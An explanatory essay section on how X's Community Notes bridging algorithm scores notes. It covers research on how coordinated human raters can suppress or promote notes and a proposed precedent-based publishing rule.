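Arena's filters are meant to remove false votes. Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), is designed to make false votes useless unless they come from people who normally disagree. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other support it, a requirement called bridging. Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm.

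The algorithm models the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The software finds the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, so two people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints without anyone labeling them in advance. X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some other checks.

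Suppose the general level is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Two notes each get 25 ratings, 20 of them from raters with viewpoint +1.

| | Helpful votes from the +1 side | Helpful votes from the −1 side | Plain average | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 80% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 16 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.6 | 0 |

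For note A, the average rating is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1
0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

which gives a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5. Note B's average is 0.8 on both sides, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.6. A plain average can't separate the two notes, but the bridging rule publishes B and not A. If 100 more people from the +1 side call note A helpful, its plain average rises to 96% while its helpfulness stays at 0.3.

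If nobody from the −1 side had rated note A, the ratings would show only that its helpfulness and viewpoint add up to 0.8. The software chooses the pair of values with the smallest total penalty. It penalises large values, and helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint, so it would choose a helpfulness of about 0.13 and a viewpoint of about 0.67. It would therefore treat most of the note's support as partisan.

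The same penalty makes notes wait for more ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works as though every note started with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If r is a note's average support after allowing for leniency and viewpoint, and k is the number of ratings, then

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

A note with r = 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with r = 0.5 needs 36. This requirement keeps a few friends from publishing a note before anyone else sees it, but it also holds back good notes. Among 529,847 unpublished notes that passed the other main checks, a third had enough support per rating but too few ratings. Many will never get enough, because raters move on. Of the older notes in this group, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

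X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. By then, most people who will see the post have already seen it. This gives a large advantage to a manipulator who only wants to keep a note hidden.

### When the filter stops catching manipulators

Nobody knows the true helpfulness of a real note, so it is hard to measure how often the algorithm is wrong. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated artificial notes and raters. They gave each note a known helpfulness and viewpoint, ran X's published code on the simulated ratings, and compared its decisions with the correct ones. Most of their datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, which were spread as unevenly as ratings on X.

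In an easy test where each of 2,000 raters rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. With realistic, sparse ratings, both rates rose to between 30% and 40% in the baseline case, which had no manipulators. Those errors were mostly close calls, since the published notes were only about 1% less helpful on average than the ones that should have been published. The results were much worse in some conditions, even with honest raters. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those published were unhelpful.

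Then the researchers made some raters mark down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this to every helpful note they rated, without coordinating with one another, the system published only unhelpful notes.

A coordinated group that marked down only helpful notes with one viewpoint had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of them. Notes with the opposite viewpoint were unaffected. When the honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, a group of as little as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of its targets.

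The sudden collapse comes from a filter meant to catch manipulators. It removes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the final verdicts on the notes. Suppose a manipulator rates 100 notes, 40 of which deserve publication. He marks those 40 as unhelpful and rates the other 60 honestly. While manipulators are rare, the verdicts are mostly right, so he matches about 60% of them and the filter removes him. But if there are enough manipulators to turn the verdicts on those 40 notes to "not helpful", he matches all 100. An honest rater then matches only 60, so the filter should remove her instead.

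In the simulations, the filter removed most of the indiscriminate manipulators while they were below about 10% of raters. It stopped working at around 12%, where the verdicts also failed. Like UMA's token votes, the filter evaluates each person against the crowd.

The 12% figure is tentative because it comes from a single simulated dataset for each combination of settings, and the manipulators in it marked down helpful notes every time. When they did so only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of raters to break the system. The simulation also represents the viewpoint of each person and note along a single dimension, as X's algorithm does, though real disagreements have more.

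X could notice a coordinated attack by watching how many notes it publishes from each side. In the simulation, the share of targeted notes published fell from about 20% to 1%. But to see that fall, X has to know which side a note belongs to, and the manipulation also makes its estimates of viewpoint less accurate. Truong and colleagues suggest getting that information from outside the system. They also suggest a filter to detect raters who persistently undervalue published notes, and encouraging raters to rate notes from both sides. But in their results, raters who mostly rated notes from the opposite side made the system easier to manipulate, even though they made fewer errors when everybody was honest.

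Manipulators can also push notes up. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming Consensus* that coordinated accounts could lift up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. X has deployed mitigations.

Neither study measured how much manipulation X's full set of defences would stop. Truong and colleagues concentrated on the viewpoint model and the helpfulness filter. Selvam and colleagues studied the viewpoint model but left out, among other things, X's detection of groups that rate together, its predictions of which notes will change status, and the waiting periods in which it collects more ratings on a promising note. The real system should therefore be harder to manipulate than these figures suggest. Several of the researchers behind the second study work on Community Notes, so they could fix the problems they found, but outsiders can't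 tell from the study how well the fixes work.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's November 2026 proposal would add a second way for a note to get published. It keeps X's estimates of raters' leniency and viewpoint, but compares a new note with notes X has already published instead of using the helpfulness score.

For each note, the rule records four things on each side of the viewpoint divide: how strongly raters supported the note, how strongly they opposed it, how many of them there were, and how many had strong partisan views. To qualify, a new note must do at least as well as five earlier published notes on all eight measures. It must also have a minimum amount of support, and no note that X rated unhelpful may match or beat it on every measure. It must still meet these conditions if one more person rates it as harshly as the rule allows.

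The precedent rule removes the nine imaginary ratings and ensures that a favourable rating never counts against a note. The current score works like an average, so a mildly favourable rating can pull a borderline note below 0.40.

Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The new rule published 75% of the notes that X published, plus 35,945 others, so using both methods would have published 39% more notes than X did. For notes that both the rule and X published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, a small improvement on a delay of a day.

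To judge quality, he used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. They rated the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, about the same as notes that only X published (86.5%), but less often than notes that both methods published (92.0%) or X's published notes overall (90.8%). About a third of the additional notes that the rule published early would have failed the same rule on the evidence available two weeks after they were written, when X fixed their status.

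He also simulated attacks by small groups of established accounts, each of which adds one rating. The table gives the share of targeted notes whose status the attackers could change.

| Attack | System | 1 account | 5 accounts | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a published note | Current core algorithm | 24.4% | 66.4% | 92.6% |
| Hide a published note | With precedents added | 5.6% | 52.5% | 91.8% |
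| Publish a pending note | Current core algorithm | 0.2% | 4.0% | 66.5% |
| Publish a pending note | With precedents added | 2.7% | 17.7% | 69.3% |

A single account can hide so many notes because published notes tend to score just above the threshold for publication. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the algorithm, their median helpfulness score was 0.416. Adding precedents makes notes harder to hide but easier to publish, because a note then appears if either method approves it. When 20 accounts work together, adding precedents makes little difference to either. These simulations leave out X's other defences.

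Laprevotte offers a stricter version, in which a note must still qualify after its strongest supporting rating is removed. Five accounts could then publish 11.9% of their targets instead of 17.7%. But the number of additional notes falls from 35,945 to 19,927, and the time saved falls to about ten minutes.

If X keeps adding to the list of precedents, it runs a longer-term risk, because each new precedent can only make the rule more permissive. If manipulators get five weak notes published, other notes with equally weak support can then be published without any manipulation. Laprevotte's test couldn't show this because it used a fixed list from before the trial period. But each new unhelpful verdict makes the rule stricter, which would limit the damage if honest raters caught the bad notes in time.

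### Whether anyone gains by correcting a rating

None of these systems rewards people more for correcting a larger error, and some discourage correction. For example, a traveller who finds an underrated hotel gets a good room at a low price, but if she praises it publicly, it may be full or more expensive next year. Regulators sometimes act against fake reviews. In 2009, a cosmetic surgery company agreed to pay $300,000 in New York to settle claims about fake reviews of itself. Such penalties make faking riskier, but they give ordinary reviewers no reason to look for fakes.

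If a rival takes first place on Arena by rigging, the developer of the displaced model has a strong reason to investigate, especially if the false ranking costs it a lot of business. That developer is the nearest thing to a paid corrector in these systems. But it cares about its own rank, so it would benefit just as much from discrediting an honest winner. It also can't correct the score by voting unless it rigs votes itself, so it has to persuade Arena to act.

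Community Notes comes closest to punishing people for correcting errors. A rater who sees that the crowd has misjudged many notes, and rates them accurately, may lose influence for disagreeing with the verdicts, and this becomes more likely as more verdicts are wrong. Writers whose first note X publishes are far more likely to write another, but publication rewards them for winning approval, whether or not the note is right. Bridging makes approval harder to fake, but it depends on differences between raters. Similarly, panels of AI debate judges improved only when their members differed.

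To pay people who correct note scores, X would need a way to settle who was right that didn't depend on volunteers choosing what to rate. X might use the ratings it collects by showing notes to people at random. A rater who thought a note's score was far too high could predict the random group's rating, and would earn more the further the score was from that rating.

A manipulator can't choose which notes X will show him, so controlling 12% of the accounts would give him about 12% of the raters X picks at random. If 80% of honest raters found a note helpful, he could lower the group's figure to about 70%, but he couldn't turn the majority against the note. However, few notes get several ratings from these random raters. In one of Laprevotte's comparisons, only 635 of 11,498 notes (5.5%) had at least three.
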